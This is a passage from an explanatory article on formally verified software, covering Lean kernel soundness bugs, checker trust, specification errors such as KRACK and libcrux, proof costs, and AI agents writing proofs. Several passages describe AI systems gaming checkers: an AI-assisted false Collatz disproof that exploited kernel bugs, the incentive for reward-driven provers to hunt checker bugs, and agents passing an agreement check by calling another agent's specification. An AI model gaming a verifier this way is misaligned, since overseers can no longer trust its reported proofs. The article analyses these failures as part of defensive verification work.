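This holds for every compression level and all data smaller than one gigabyte (1,073,741,824 bytes). In June, Lean's developers showed a later version that lets the caller choose the size limit.

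The theorem covers only files that came from compress, which excludes damaged files and files that an attacker has built by hand. It also does not require the compressed data to be smaller than the original, so two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it.

In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) used an AI agent, Claude, to look for faults in lean-zip. The theorems and documentation were removed first, so that the agent would not give up early if it learned that the code had been proved correct. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the library 105,823,818 times on altered files. The agent also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib.

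It found two defects. The more serious one was in the Lean runtime routine that allocates memory for arrays. The routine adds a few bytes for its own records to the requested size. If the request is close to the largest number the machine can represent, the sum exceeds that limit and wraps round to a small number. The program then receives a tiny block of memory and may write far more data than fits. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had this defect, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

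The other defect was in lean-zip's own code for reading archives. An archive records the size of its contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the figure. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes therefore made the program crash. The standard unzip program first compares the recorded size with the size of the file. Before the test, the blogger had assumed that all the remaining code was proved, but this module had no theorems, which shows that even someone who studies a proved library closely can misjudge which parts are proved.

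The agent found no memory errors in the code that Lean generated from lean-zip: no reads or writes outside a buffer, no use of memory after its release, and no undefined behaviour. This is a good result for a file-format library, but it is probably due largely to Lean, which prevents most of these errors in any program, proved or not. The tools looked mainly for crashes and misuse of memory, so they could easily have missed a file that decompressed to the wrong contents. The theorem is much better evidence against that kind of error than the 105 million runs.

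### Errors in the proof checker

The software around a proof checker can report a false success even if the checker's core is sound. When the underlying prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool approved every program, including one that asserted a falsehood. The tool read the verifier's first message, which gave an error count of zero, and stopped before the next, which reported the crash. The copy of the prover supplied with IronFleet failed to start because it came with incompatible libraries, so a user could have seen every proof succeed without the prover checking any of them. The developers fixed both faults after Fonseca and colleagues reported them.

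In the summer of 2026, people found errors in Lean's proof kernel. Several were *soundness bugs*, which let a kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Any soundness bug is serious in theory, because a user can derive every statement from one contradiction.

The known bugs mostly matter when someone is deliberately trying to get the kernel to accept an invalid proof. Lean users can write metaprograms, programs that construct proofs, and these can pass material to the kernel without the checks that Lean normally makes first. For proofs from people or AI systems that might cheat, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator. It builds the suspect proof in a sandbox and checks it separately. According to Lean's documentation, it can also run nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

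Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) list 12 changes to the kernel and identify five as fixes for soundness bugs. The table gives the first release that contained each fix.

| Release | What was wrong | Could it fool comparator without nanoda? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | The kernel accepted definitions with undefined variables in them | No |
| 28 July | It did not check some arguments of nested data types | Yes |
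| 10 August | It failed to recognise some expressions as logical propositions | Yes |
| 10 August | Users could choose names that clashed with the kernel's internal ones | No |
| 10 August | An error in the module system | No |

Patrick Hulin found the first of these with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's notes on the fix, exploiting the defect required a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat.

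The bug fixed on 28 July attracted much more attention. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers proposed a fix within an hour and released it the same day. De Moura describes the bug as a programming error, not a flaw in Lean's logic, in an account that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

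The false disproof had also passed nanoda. Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel omitted, but the copy used was a week old and had a different bug, which Jeremy Chen had already reported and the developers had fixed. The proof exploited both bugs at once. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it, and in its notes on the July 28 release, the Lean project urges users who check untrusted proofs to update both programs. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

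The security company Trail of Bits found a defect outside the kernel. Lean can evaluate an expression by having the kernel work it out from the logical definition, or by compiling it and running the result, which is much faster. For one string function, the two methods gave different answers when the input was an enormous number, so a proof that used both could derive a contradiction. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows a few lines that "prove" the theorem this way.

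A proof that relies on compiled code adds the compiler to the trusted base. Lean records this as an extra axiom, an assumption accepted without proof. Anyone who listed the false proof's axioms in Lean would have seen it. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

These bugs are no reason to doubt Fermat's Last Theorem or any other particular result. Once developers have fixed a kernel, users can recheck existing proofs with it, which takes little computing time. In late November 2026, Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test of checkers, measured the processor time needed to check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The official kernel took about 34 minutes and the fastest independent one about a minute.

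### Who checks the checker?

The Lean bugs revived an old objection to formal proof. In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because other people have read, criticised and reused its proof, and that proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to do this. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) returned to the subject in November, after OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical papers, 162 of them with proofs checked in Lean.

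Part of DeMillo and Lipton's argument is that a proof checker is itself a program, so anyone who relies on it must trust the people who wrote it, the compiler that built it, the operating system underneath, and so on without end. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture on compilers, which showed that reading a program's source code is not enough to trust it, since the tools that process the code may be compromised. They conclude that machine checking only hides the need for trust. They add that one undetected false result in a shared library could support any number of false theorems, and that AI now produces proofs faster than people can read them.

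The regress is real, but its length matters less than how likely each part is to fail and whether anyone would notice. DeMillo and Lipton wrongly include the AI's chain of reasoning among the things users must trust. The purpose of a kernel is to make that trust unnecessary. If the kernel works and the theorem means what people think it means, it does not matter who or what produced the proof.

The traditional reply is to keep the kernel small enough for a few experts to understand completely. The bugs of 2026 weaken this reply for Lean, because its kernel has to handle complicated features such as nested data types, which caused two of the five soundness bugs. Other proof assistants have had similar trouble. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic post by Isabelle's creator, Lawrence Paulson, acknowledges that soundness bugs have been found in Isabelle too.

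Researchers can also prove a kernel correct, at least in part. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) proved correct parts of a Lean checker written in Lean, and found a soundness bug in the process. Lean checked this proof, so it still relies on a checker that could be wrong, but a mistake would now have to get past both the programmer and the proof.

Independent checkers are another safeguard. If two checkers each accepted one bad proof in a million, and their errors were unrelated, both would accept only one in a trillion. By late November 2026, the Kernel Arena had 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program, in languages from Rust to COBOL. The organisers tested them on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel, nanoda and 13 others rejected all 97, while the rest accepted, declined or failed to finish at least one. Many of these proofs target known errors, so the results are weaker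 evidence about errors that nobody has found yet.

DeMillo and Lipton attribute nanoda's failure in July to blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel, but according to de Moura the two bugs were unrelated. Their explanation better fits lean4lean, because it inherited its bug.

The one-in-a-trillion estimate is for honest mistakes, which would have to hit two unrelated bugs by accident, so it does not cover someone who searches for a proof that both checkers will accept. Kumar's AI-assisted false disproof used a bug in nanoda that had been reported only days earlier. He thinks this was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report. An AI system that is rewarded whenever a checker accepts its proof has a reason to look for such bugs, so AI developers need more protection than mathematicians did.

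Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, addresses this problem for automatic provers such as Verus. For each proof obligation, Verus asks a solver called z3 whether a counterexample exists. If z3 finds one, anyone can check it. But if it answers that none exists, there is nothing to inspect, and z3 is a large program that has had dozens of soundness bugs. Philipp therefore requires the solver to supply a certificate, a list of small steps that a much simpler program can check. Suppose the solver says that these four statements cannot all be true:

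1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate needs two steps. First, x must be true, because if it were false, statement 1 would make y true and statement 2 would fail. Second, x cannot be true, because statement 3 would then make y true and statement 4 would fail. As with CompCert's register allocation, only the small checker needs a proof, so the search can stay unproved.

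In Philipp's project, AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and a person reviewed the specifications. For most kinds of certificate, the agents built two checkers, one proved in Isabelle and one in Verus. The checkers certified all 3,726 queries that Verus sent to z3 for 20 Rust packages, including the packages that contain the checkers. The project also found soundness bugs in five solvers, including z3, and in three existing proof checkers.

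Philipp then attacked the system by planting defects in it. The proved checkers stopped every attack, but the unproved tools that enforce the rules on the agents failed in six places, which he fixed. In another test, he swapped the commands that report success and failure. The altered checker still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. Philipp extended the proof to cover the choice between the two commands, but users still have to trust the few lines that print the message, Isabelle's kernel, the compilers, the code that reads the input files, and the people who reviewed the specifications.

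## Errors in the specification

Philipp's proved checkers can confirm that a proof is valid, but the people who review his specifications have no such tool. A specification can be wrong in three ways. Suppose again that a payroll office wants its staff sorted by age, youngest first:

- *A wrong statement.* The specification requires the wrong thing. It asks for decreasing age, so the program puts the oldest first.
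- *A missing requirement.* Everything in the specification is right, but it leaves out something the office needs, such as keeping people of the same age in alphabetical order.
- *A false axiom.* The proof assumes something untrue about a thing outside the program. For example, it assumes that a library routine returns everyone's correct age, but the routine returns 0 for people born on 29 February.

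No proof checker can detect a requirement that the specification misstates or omits, because the checker receives only a program, a specification and a proof. For example, an office may want its youngest staff listed first but submit a specification that puts the oldest first. Another office that wants the oldest first could submit the same three files. The specification is wrong only for the first office, so the files alone can't show whether it is correct.

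A wrong requirement in a specification sometimes comes to light by accident. If the programmer misreads it and happens to write the intended program, the proof fails, and someone has to find out whether the program or the specification is wrong. A missing requirement can't be discovered this way, because any program that meets the full list of requirements also meets the list with one item removed.

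False axioms are easier to find, at least in principle, because people can test what they describe. Examples include seL4's assumption about cache operations and CompCert's model of a few processor instructions.

### A missing requirement in Wi-Fi security

The WPA2 protocol protected most Wi-Fi connections in the 2010s. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gives a formal proof of the protocol's correctness. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the key reinstallation attack (KRACK), which could let an attacker read traffic on WPA2 networks without knowing the password but does not contradict the proof.

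When a phone joins a network, it and the router go through a *four-way handshake*. Both already have a shared secret, which on a home network comes from the password.

1. The router sends a random number.
2. The phone picks its own random number, combines both numbers with the shared secret to get a session key, and sends its number to the router.
3. The router computes the same key and tells the phone to go ahead.
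4. The phone *installs* the key, which means that it gets ready to encrypt with it, and sends a confirmation.

The phone then encrypts each packet of data using the session key and a packet number, which starts at 0 and goes up by one with each packet. It computes a string of random-looking bits, called a keystream, from the key and the number. It flips each data bit that lines up with a 1 in the keystream and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, the keystream 1011 turns 0110 into 1101.

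Researchers had proved two things about this design:

- *The handshake.* Only the phone and the router know the session key, and each has confirmed the other's identity.
- *The encryption.* An attacker without the key cannot read the packets, provided the phone never uses the same packet number twice with the same key.

The handshake proof holds even if an attacker tampers with or replays messages. But it does not cover how often the phone installs the key, so nobody had shown that the condition in the encryption proof was met. IronFleet's specification had a similar gap, because it did not require a server to carry out each request only once.

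In the attack, someone within radio range blocks the phone's confirmation in step 4. The router receives no confirmation, so it sends its last message again. The phone, following the standard, reinstalls the same key and resets the packet number to 0. Its next packets therefore use the same keystreams as earlier ones.

Suppose the new packet 0 contains 0011, which the keystream 1011 turns into 1000. The attacker has now seen 1101 and 1000. If he guesses that the first packet contained 0110, he can compare it with 1101 to get the keystream, and then decrypt the second packet. Android 6 made this easier, because reinstalling the key replaced it with an all-zero key.

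The attacker never learns the original session key, so both theorems remain true. *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, by the verification company Galois, makes this point and says this behaviour was intentionally left out of the proofs. That is a fair defence of He and colleagues, but not of anyone who took their result to mean WPA2 was secure. Galois admits that researchers are tempted to promote their work with statements like "we have proved this protocol secure".

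In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Vanhoef notes that for over a decade nobody had found an attack on the WPA2 handshake apart from password guessing. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (Cryptography Engineering, 2017), Matthew Green suggests that one reason is that people had studied the handshake and the encryption separately, but apparently nobody had looked closely at how they fitted together. He also blames the IEEE, which publishes the standard, for making its documents hard for researchers to obtain and for never defining the handshake precisely.

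Fixing the flaw was also difficult. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed a countermeasure, and the IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018, the two researchers found new variants of the attack that got around both.

Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, then built the first model detailed enough to show the attacks. It includes a power-saving mode that looks irrelevant to security but that one of the 2018 variants exploited. Such models usually treat encryption as perfect, but this one lets the attacker exploit repeated packet numbers. Without countermeasures, the model reproduced the known attacks. With some of the later countermeasures in place, the researchers proved that the keys stay secret. Their proof came 15 years after the first and covers the design of WPA2 but not the code in any particular phone.

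### Wrong statements in cryptographic libraries

HACL* is a cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use. Researchers at Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University wrote it in F*, a language for programs with proofs. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), by one of the developers, gives the library's record over nine years. The library has 245,000 lines of proved F*, from which tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. The developers twice found an error in a specification and had to change the code and proofs as well.

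Users more often found bugs in another 1,800 lines of unproved C, such as code that handles byte order on different processors. Bhargavan does not say how many they found, but those lines make up only 1.3% of the generated code, so the bugs were concentrated there. Two specification errors in nine years is a very good record, but the developers did the counting, and other errors could remain in any part of the specification that nobody has compared with the standard.

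Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, also develops a newer library called libcrux. It includes ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, two standard methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unproved code, and one of those caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs:

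| Part of libcrux | Error |
|---|---|
| ML-KEM decompression | The specification rounds with the wrong constant |
| ML-KEM encryption | The specification adds two lists of numbers without first converting them to the same form |
| ML-KEM serialization | A lemma states that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit |
| ML-DSA multiplication | The specification computes x · x instead of x · y |

Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, describes the three ML-KEM errors in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, where "CE Labs" means Cryspen. The running program was correct in all four cases.

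The decompression error is the easiest to follow. ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328. To keep messages short, the sender compresses each number to d bits, and the receiver scales it back up to roughly the original. For a compressed number y, the standard requires:

decompress(y) = 3329 · y / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number

Whole-number division on a computer rounds down, so programmers first add half the divisor to round to the nearest whole number. For example, 15/4 is 3.75, which rounds down to 3, but (15 + 2)/4 is 4.25, which rounds down to 4. Decompression divides by 2^d, so the amount to add is 2^(d−1). In the specification, the author used 1,664 for both decompression and compression. That number is half of 3,329, rounded down, and is correct for compression, which divides by 3,329, but not for decompression.

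If d is 4, the divisor is 16 and the amount to add is 8, but the specification adds 1664. For y = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 1664/16 = 104. For y = 1, the standard gives 208 and the specification gives 312.

The two formulas disagree on every input for d = 1, 4, 5 and 10. For d = 11, they disagree on 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs, because the divisor is so large that the wrong constant matters less. Symbolic Software says that they disagree on every input for d = 11 as well.

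The specification contained the error from August 2024 until at least February 2026. Because the program used the right constant, any attempt to prove that it matched the specification would have failed and revealed the error. This contradicts Symbolic Software's argument that even complete proofs would only have shown the program to be correct by the wrong definition. The main fault was that nobody ran the proof for the relevant module, which Cryspen's build system accepted without checking.

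The 12-bit lemma survived for the same reason. Its module's proofs were slow to check, and the build system skipped such modules by default.

### A false axiom about multiplication

Some ML-DSA code uses processor instructions that multiply many pairs of numbers at once. F* cannot check what these instructions do, so the proofs need axioms about them. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) reports that the specification defined the product of x and y as x · x, probably through a copying error. The specification then listed about five unproved axioms, including the axiom that multiplying by zero gives zero.

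The definition and the axioms contradict each other. If x is 3 and y is 0, the definition gives 9 and the axioms give 0. A prover can derive anything from such a contradiction, but this one stayed hidden because the specification also kept the automatic prover from using the body of the definition.

Symbolic Software's conclusion that every ML-DSA proof about these instructions has an unsound foundation is probably too strong. As long as the definition stays hidden, the prover uses only the axioms, and the ones the post describes are true of real multiplication. The danger was that a later proof might use the definition as well. Comparing the definition with the real instruction on a few pairs of numbers would have exposed the error.

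### Where Cryspen and its critic disagree

Bhargavan's post appeared a week after Symbolic Software published its first findings, which were all in unproved code. He acknowledged two of those bugs, one of them his own mistake, and stressed that libcrux was an early release with only some modules proved. He also wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". His post does not address the four errors in specifications and proofs, because Symbolic Software published them later.

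Both sides agree that most bugs are in unproved code and that proved libraries still need testing. They disagree about three things:

- *What counts as verified code.* Bhargavan's statement is compatible with all four errors if he meant only the program that runs. Kobeissi also counts the specifications and proofs.
- *Whether Cryspen runs its proofs.* Bhargavan says that every change must reverify all the code before Cryspen accepts it. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found that no automatic process ever switches on checking for the slow modules.
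- *Whether Cryspen tells users what has a proof.* Bhargavan says that the repository documents this carefully. Symbolic Software found a status page that listed the module with the 12-bit lemma as fully verified, although a comment in the module itself gave a lower status.

The last two are questions of fact, and Symbolic Software supports its position with file names and settings that anyone can look up. The company sells cryptographic audits and later released a competitor to hpke-rs, so it has a commercial interest, but a reader can confirm the decompression error with a pocket calculator.

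Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) also criticizes Cryspen for advertising libcrux as offering "the highest level of assurance". Bhargavan said Cryspen had started revising its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely. Cryspen's *Security Policy* promises security advisories for every release that fixes bugs from February 2026 onward. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

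Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library. He found the same types of failure in both, but the projects differed greatly in how well they documented the failures and whether they ran their proofs automatically.

### How people check specifications

Developers can't prove that a specification matches what people want, but they can look for mismatches. The simplest way is to run the specification on inputs for which the standard gives the right answer. A test with y = 0 would have revealed the decompression error. The specification must be executable for this to work, so Galois recommends languages such as its own Cryptol, in which it can both run and resemble the mathematics in the standard. Ordinary tests would not have revealed KRACK, however, because a network with that flaw works normally until someone attacks it.

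Another way to find errors in a specification is to prove something that ought to follow from it. For sorting, one might prove that the output is as long as the input. Work on seL4's integrity proof revealed the mistaken timer setting in this way. Cremers and his co-authors also checked that their model reproduced the known attacks before they relied on it to rule out others.

A third method uses deliberately broken programs, or mutants. *MutDafny* (2025) applies it to Dafny, one of the automatic provers. A tool makes a small change to a proved program, imitating a common programming mistake, and reruns the prover. If the mutant behaves differently but still passes, the specification may be too weak. For instance, deleting the insertion step from insertion sort produces the routine that always returns an empty list, which still passes if the specification lacks the permutation condition.

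Mutants, which are copies of a program with small random changes, show where a specification allows more than the program does. They are less useful when the program lacks something important. Phones using WPA2 reinstalled keys because they followed the standard, and mutants of their code would probably not have led anyone to question that behavior.

Developers can also have two people, or two AI agents, formalise the same text independently and compare the results. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) tests this with eligibility rules. One agent writes the specification, another writes a program, and Dafny checks whether the two match. But the second agent can pass this check by writing a program that calls the first agent's specification, so the researchers search for such calls and don't count them as agreement. They also try mutants, in case the two agents have agreed on a specification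 that is too weak. Even real agreement proves little about a requirement missing from the original text, since both agents started from that text.

### What a correct specification is worth to an AI agent

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these methods to measure how much specifications help an AI agent fix bugs. It started with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, each with a known fix and hidden tests. For each issue, AI agents wrote a formal specification, a version of the fix in a language that a prover can handle, and a proof. The agents also wrote axioms about existing functions that the fix calls but does not change.

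In one issue, the plotting library matplotlib cut off parts of some histograms. The specification requires every point to lie inside the plot's bounding box and each side of the box to touch at least one point. Without the second condition, a program could satisfy the specification by drawing an enormous box.

Ma and colleagues accepted a specification only if it passed a series of checks:

- The fixed code had to pass and the original faulty code had to fail.
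- A high proportion of mutants of the fixed code had to fail.
- AI auditors tried to find correct behaviour that the specification forbade, and incorrect programs that it allowed.
- Other auditors ran the real functions on many inputs and rejected any axiom that turned out to be false even once.

None of this can guarantee a match with what the person who reported the bug intended. On a second, harder set of 266 tasks, the method failed on 22 because the fix changed nothing that preconditions and postconditions can describe. Most of those fixes only renamed or moved code.

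They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix the 500 issues under different conditions. The ranges cover three different provers.

| What the agent had besides the issue | Fixes that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A prover, with the agent writing its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A prover and a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |
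| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

A correct formal specification raised the average to 95.1% and removed about two thirds of the failures. Less than half of that gain came from learning where the fix belonged. Specifications the agent wrote itself made almost no difference.

The English specifications look best in this table, but the hidden tests missed many faults. When AI auditors searched for inputs on which a fix behaved differently from the official one, the English specifications' score fell from 97.8% to 80.0%. With formal specifications, the average fell only from 95.1% to 94.2% when the code also had to pass the proof. This comparison is rough because the two checks are different. The auditors also found differences in nearly a third of the fixes that were written without any specification and had passed the tests. Some of these differences may be harmless,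 because a bug can have more than one good fix.

In a separate experiment, the agent had to write a specification from the issue and the existing code, and three AI auditors judged it. On average, 56% of the specifications passed. The table groups the failures by the three kinds of error, and a specification could fail for more than one reason.

| What was wrong | Kind of error | Share of specifications |
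|---|---|---|
| It did not cover everything the issue required | Missing requirement | 42.5% |
| It forbade correct behaviour | Wrong statement | 13.1% |
| It accepted faulty code in a function it covered | Missing requirement | 3.9% |
| Its precondition excluded valid inputs | Missing requirement | 3.1% |
| It assumed something false about existing code | False axiom | 1.9% |

The agent was good at describing the functions it covered, but it often covered too few. A real fix usually involves several functions, and a proof about two of them does not rule out a mistake in a third.

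Ma and colleagues audited the specifications that the agent had written for its own use and found that 92% of those from failed attempts to fix a bug were faulty, compared with 51% of those from successful attempts. This doesn't show that faulty specifications caused the failures, since a difficult issue makes both the specification and the fix harder to write, and the agent often fixed the bug despite a faulty specification.

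## What proof costs and how AI has changed it

To prove software correct, developers have to write a specification and a proof, build tools for both, and repair the proof whenever the code changes. For seL4, the proof and the tools took most of the effort. Since 2025, AI agents have greatly reduced the effort needed to write and repair proofs, but experts still spend a lot of time deciding what to prove and checking that the agents have proved it.

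### Three proofs by people

The figures for CompCert's first version below come from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*.

| | seL4 | CompCert | Paris line 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 8,700 lines of C | A C compiler, written in Rocq | 86,000 lines of Ada |
| Proof | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | 42,000 lines of Rocq, including the compiler | 27,800 proof obligations, 8.1% of them proved by hand |
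| Effort | About 25 person-years for the whole project | About 3 person-years, over five years | 7.1 person-months for the proofs by hand |

The effort figures for seL4 and CompCert are not directly comparable. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* reports that only about 12 of seL4's 25 person-years went into the kernel proof. Most of the rest went into tools, proof libraries and a mathematical model of C. If the 12 person-years produced all 200,000 lines of proof, the team wrote about 17,000 lines per person-year, compared with 14,000 for CompCert. By this rough measure, seL4 took more effort mainly because its proof was longer.

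The figure for line 14 leaves out the work of writing and refining the B models. Mentré gives a fuller breakdown for the Canarsie Line. Writing the requirements in B took 28 person-months, about half of the recorded effort. Refinement, manual proof and functional testing each took nine person-months, or about a sixth.

Proof in B takes little human effort because of its automatic prover. People proved about 2,250 obligations by hand on line 14, at 317 per person-month, and about 1,440 at Roissy, at 313 per person-month. Since the rates were almost the same, Roissy's proof took less time only because the prover left fewer obligations to prove by hand.

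The first proof is also only part of the work. CompCert's verified core has since grown to about 149,000 lines of Rocq, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it took several dozen person-years.

### The price of a verified line

Published costs for seL4 range from $230 to $700 per line of C because they include different work.

| Cost per line | What it includes |
|---|---|
| About $700 | All 25 person-years, including tools, libraries and models that the team later abandoned |
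| Under $400 | Design, code and proof, without the tools and libraries |
| Under $350 | The 12 person-years on the kernel proof |
| About $230 | An estimate for the same team verifying a similar kernel again |

The $400 figure comes from Heiser's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), and the others come from Klein. Klein's figures imply about $250,000 per person-year. At that rate, the difference between $350 and $400 per line would pay for a little under two person-years over the whole kernel, which is plausible for designing and coding such a small one.

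The usual comparison is with the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products. Klein quotes $1,000 per line for level 6, the second highest, which requires proofs about the design but relies on testing and inspection to connect the design to the code. He admits the comparison is not entirely fair, because the scheme mostly concerns security properties and certification involves more than verification. Heiser gives the same figure as an estimate by Green Hills, which makes a rival kernel. If Klein's figure has the same source, the comparison depends on one vendor's estimate.

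Ordinary software is cheaper than verified software. Heiser says that seL4 cost two to three times as much per line as Pistachio, an earlier microkernel without proofs, not counting later work on Pistachio's bugs. Klein, Andronick and colleagues estimate in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that seL4 cost about five times as much as good conventional engineering.

Before AI agents could help, Heiser's group tried to close this gap with Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C code and a proof that the translation is correct. In a trial on two file-system functions, proof effort fell from 1.4 to 0.6 person-years per thousand lines. Heiser warned that these were small pieces of code and that effort grows roughly with the square of code size.

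### How effort grows with size

Klein and colleagues searched seL4's records for patterns that could help managers predict how much effort a proof would take. Longer specifications went with proportionally longer code, and longer proofs took proportionally more effort. But proof length grew with the square of the statement's size, measured as the number of different definitions in the statement that the proof used. A theorem with 200 such definitions would therefore need a proof about four times as long as one with 100.

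A likely reason is that parts of a kernel can interfere with one another. If a kernel has 10 operations and 10 invariants, someone has to show that each operation preserves each invariant, which makes 100 cases. With 100 of each, there are 10,000 cases.

Suppose that a system has 87,000 lines, ten times as many as seL4, and a specification that is ten times as large. If effort grows with the square of size, the proof takes 10² = 100 times as much work:

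12 person-years × 100 = 1,200 person-years

A team of 100 people would need 12 years. At $250,000 per person-year, the proof would cost $300 million, or about $3,450 per line.

The estimate is much lower if the system consists of ten parts that hardly affect one another. Ten proofs of seL4's size would take 120 person-years, plus the work of proving that the parts fit together. Klein expects most application software to divide up more easily than a microkernel does. The railway projects also suggest that proof effort need not grow with the square of a system's size, since Roissy has 1.8 times as much Ada as line 14 but only 1.6 times as many proof obligations.

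The seL4 pattern is also less certain than the calculation makes it look. It describes individual theorems, and the steepness of the curve varied widely between projects. Klein and colleagues cite a later study of about 200 developments in Isabelle's public archive, of which only about 50 fitted the pattern well. Software proofs were prominent among these.

### AI and the seL4 theorems

seL4's thousands of theorems have become a common test of AI provers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, report that their model proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from the parts of the proof that the seL4 project considers important. The best earlier result was 27.06%, though on a different set of 340 theorems.

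*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, July 2026) reported a success rate of up to 77.6% on another seL4 benchmark. The system uses a small language model, trained on existing seL4 proofs, to suggest the next proof step. Isabelle tries each suggestion, and other tools repair failed steps and discard steps that lead to a false statement. The system then continues from the most promising position. If the search fails, it passes the best positions to Sledgehammer, Isabelle's automatic prover.

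The 77.6% is a share of theorems, and most of the proved theorems were easy. Their human proofs in the original project total 6,235 lines, only 36.2% of the proof lines in the benchmark. Those proofs average about three lines, while the human proofs of the remaining theorems average nearly 18. For theorems with human proofs of more than 10 lines, the success rate was about 20%.

Even 36.2% overstates the share of the whole job. People had already written the specification, stated each theorem correctly and proved the lemmas it relied on. In a new project, someone has to find the lemmas, and many statements are false as first written.

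He and colleagues also estimate that their system would save experts 79.8% of their proof-writing effort if the experts wrote the start of each difficult proof and the system finished it. But this average gives a two-line proof the same weight as a 50-line one, and nearly all of the 79.8% comes from the 77.6% of theorems that the system proved without help.

Specialised systems like these may already be out of date. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that general coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, do better than purpose-built proof systems for Coq.

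### From single functions to whole systems

The programmer Adam Langley tried such tools on a small problem and described the result in ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). He had written a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a widely used compression format. The decompressor builds a table of numbered states. Each state belongs to one symbol and leads to a range of possible next states. In his example with 16 states, numbered 0 to 15, the letter B has five states, which lead to 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15. These ranges cover every number exactly once, so exactly one of B's states leads to any given next state.

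Langley wanted to prove that this holds for every symbol in every table his function can build, as well as three other properties, such as the table having the right size. Several language models proved it in about 20 minutes each, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. They had to change his code to make the proof easier. Langley warns that effort may grow quickly in larger systems. He also tried to prove optimised assembly code the same way, but this worked only for tiny functions.

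Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, used an agent to write a proof of about 7,800 lines for one compiler pass in roughly 96 hours. Experts had taken several months to write the proof for a similar pass, but the agent had their proof as a template.

By autumn 2026, AI agents were proving whole systems. The most useful comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports that proving properties of xv6's compiled code took 102 days, including building the proof framework. AI subscriptions cost under $3,000, not including the cost of rented computers.

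One of their theorems is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a fixed set of error messages on the screen. The proof covers several processor cores running at once and power failures at any moment, which seL4's proof does not. But it does not show that the system ever responds, or that secret data cannot leak from one program to another. The work exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program. In one case, creating too many links to a file made a counter overflow, and deleting a link then crashed the kernel.

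If Kaashoek and Zeldovich had both worked on nothing else for 102 days, they would have spent 0.56 person-years, about a twentieth of the 12 spent on the proof of seL4's kernel, which is similar in size. This comparison somewhat overstates how much labour the agents saved, because the two researchers could start from an existing model of the processor and a well-developed logic for concurrent programs.

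The agents' proofs are also much longer, with about 109 lines of proof per line of code in the kernel-specific part, compared with about 23 for seL4. When agents write the proofs, length is a poor guide to human effort, so the seL4 group's formulas probably no longer apply. But xv6 is smaller than seL4, so its low cost does not show how the agents' work grows with size.

Several other projects had one person directing agents:

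- Wang and colleagues moved CompCert's verified core from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The agents proved all 4,908 obligations and used at least 83.5 billion tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes.
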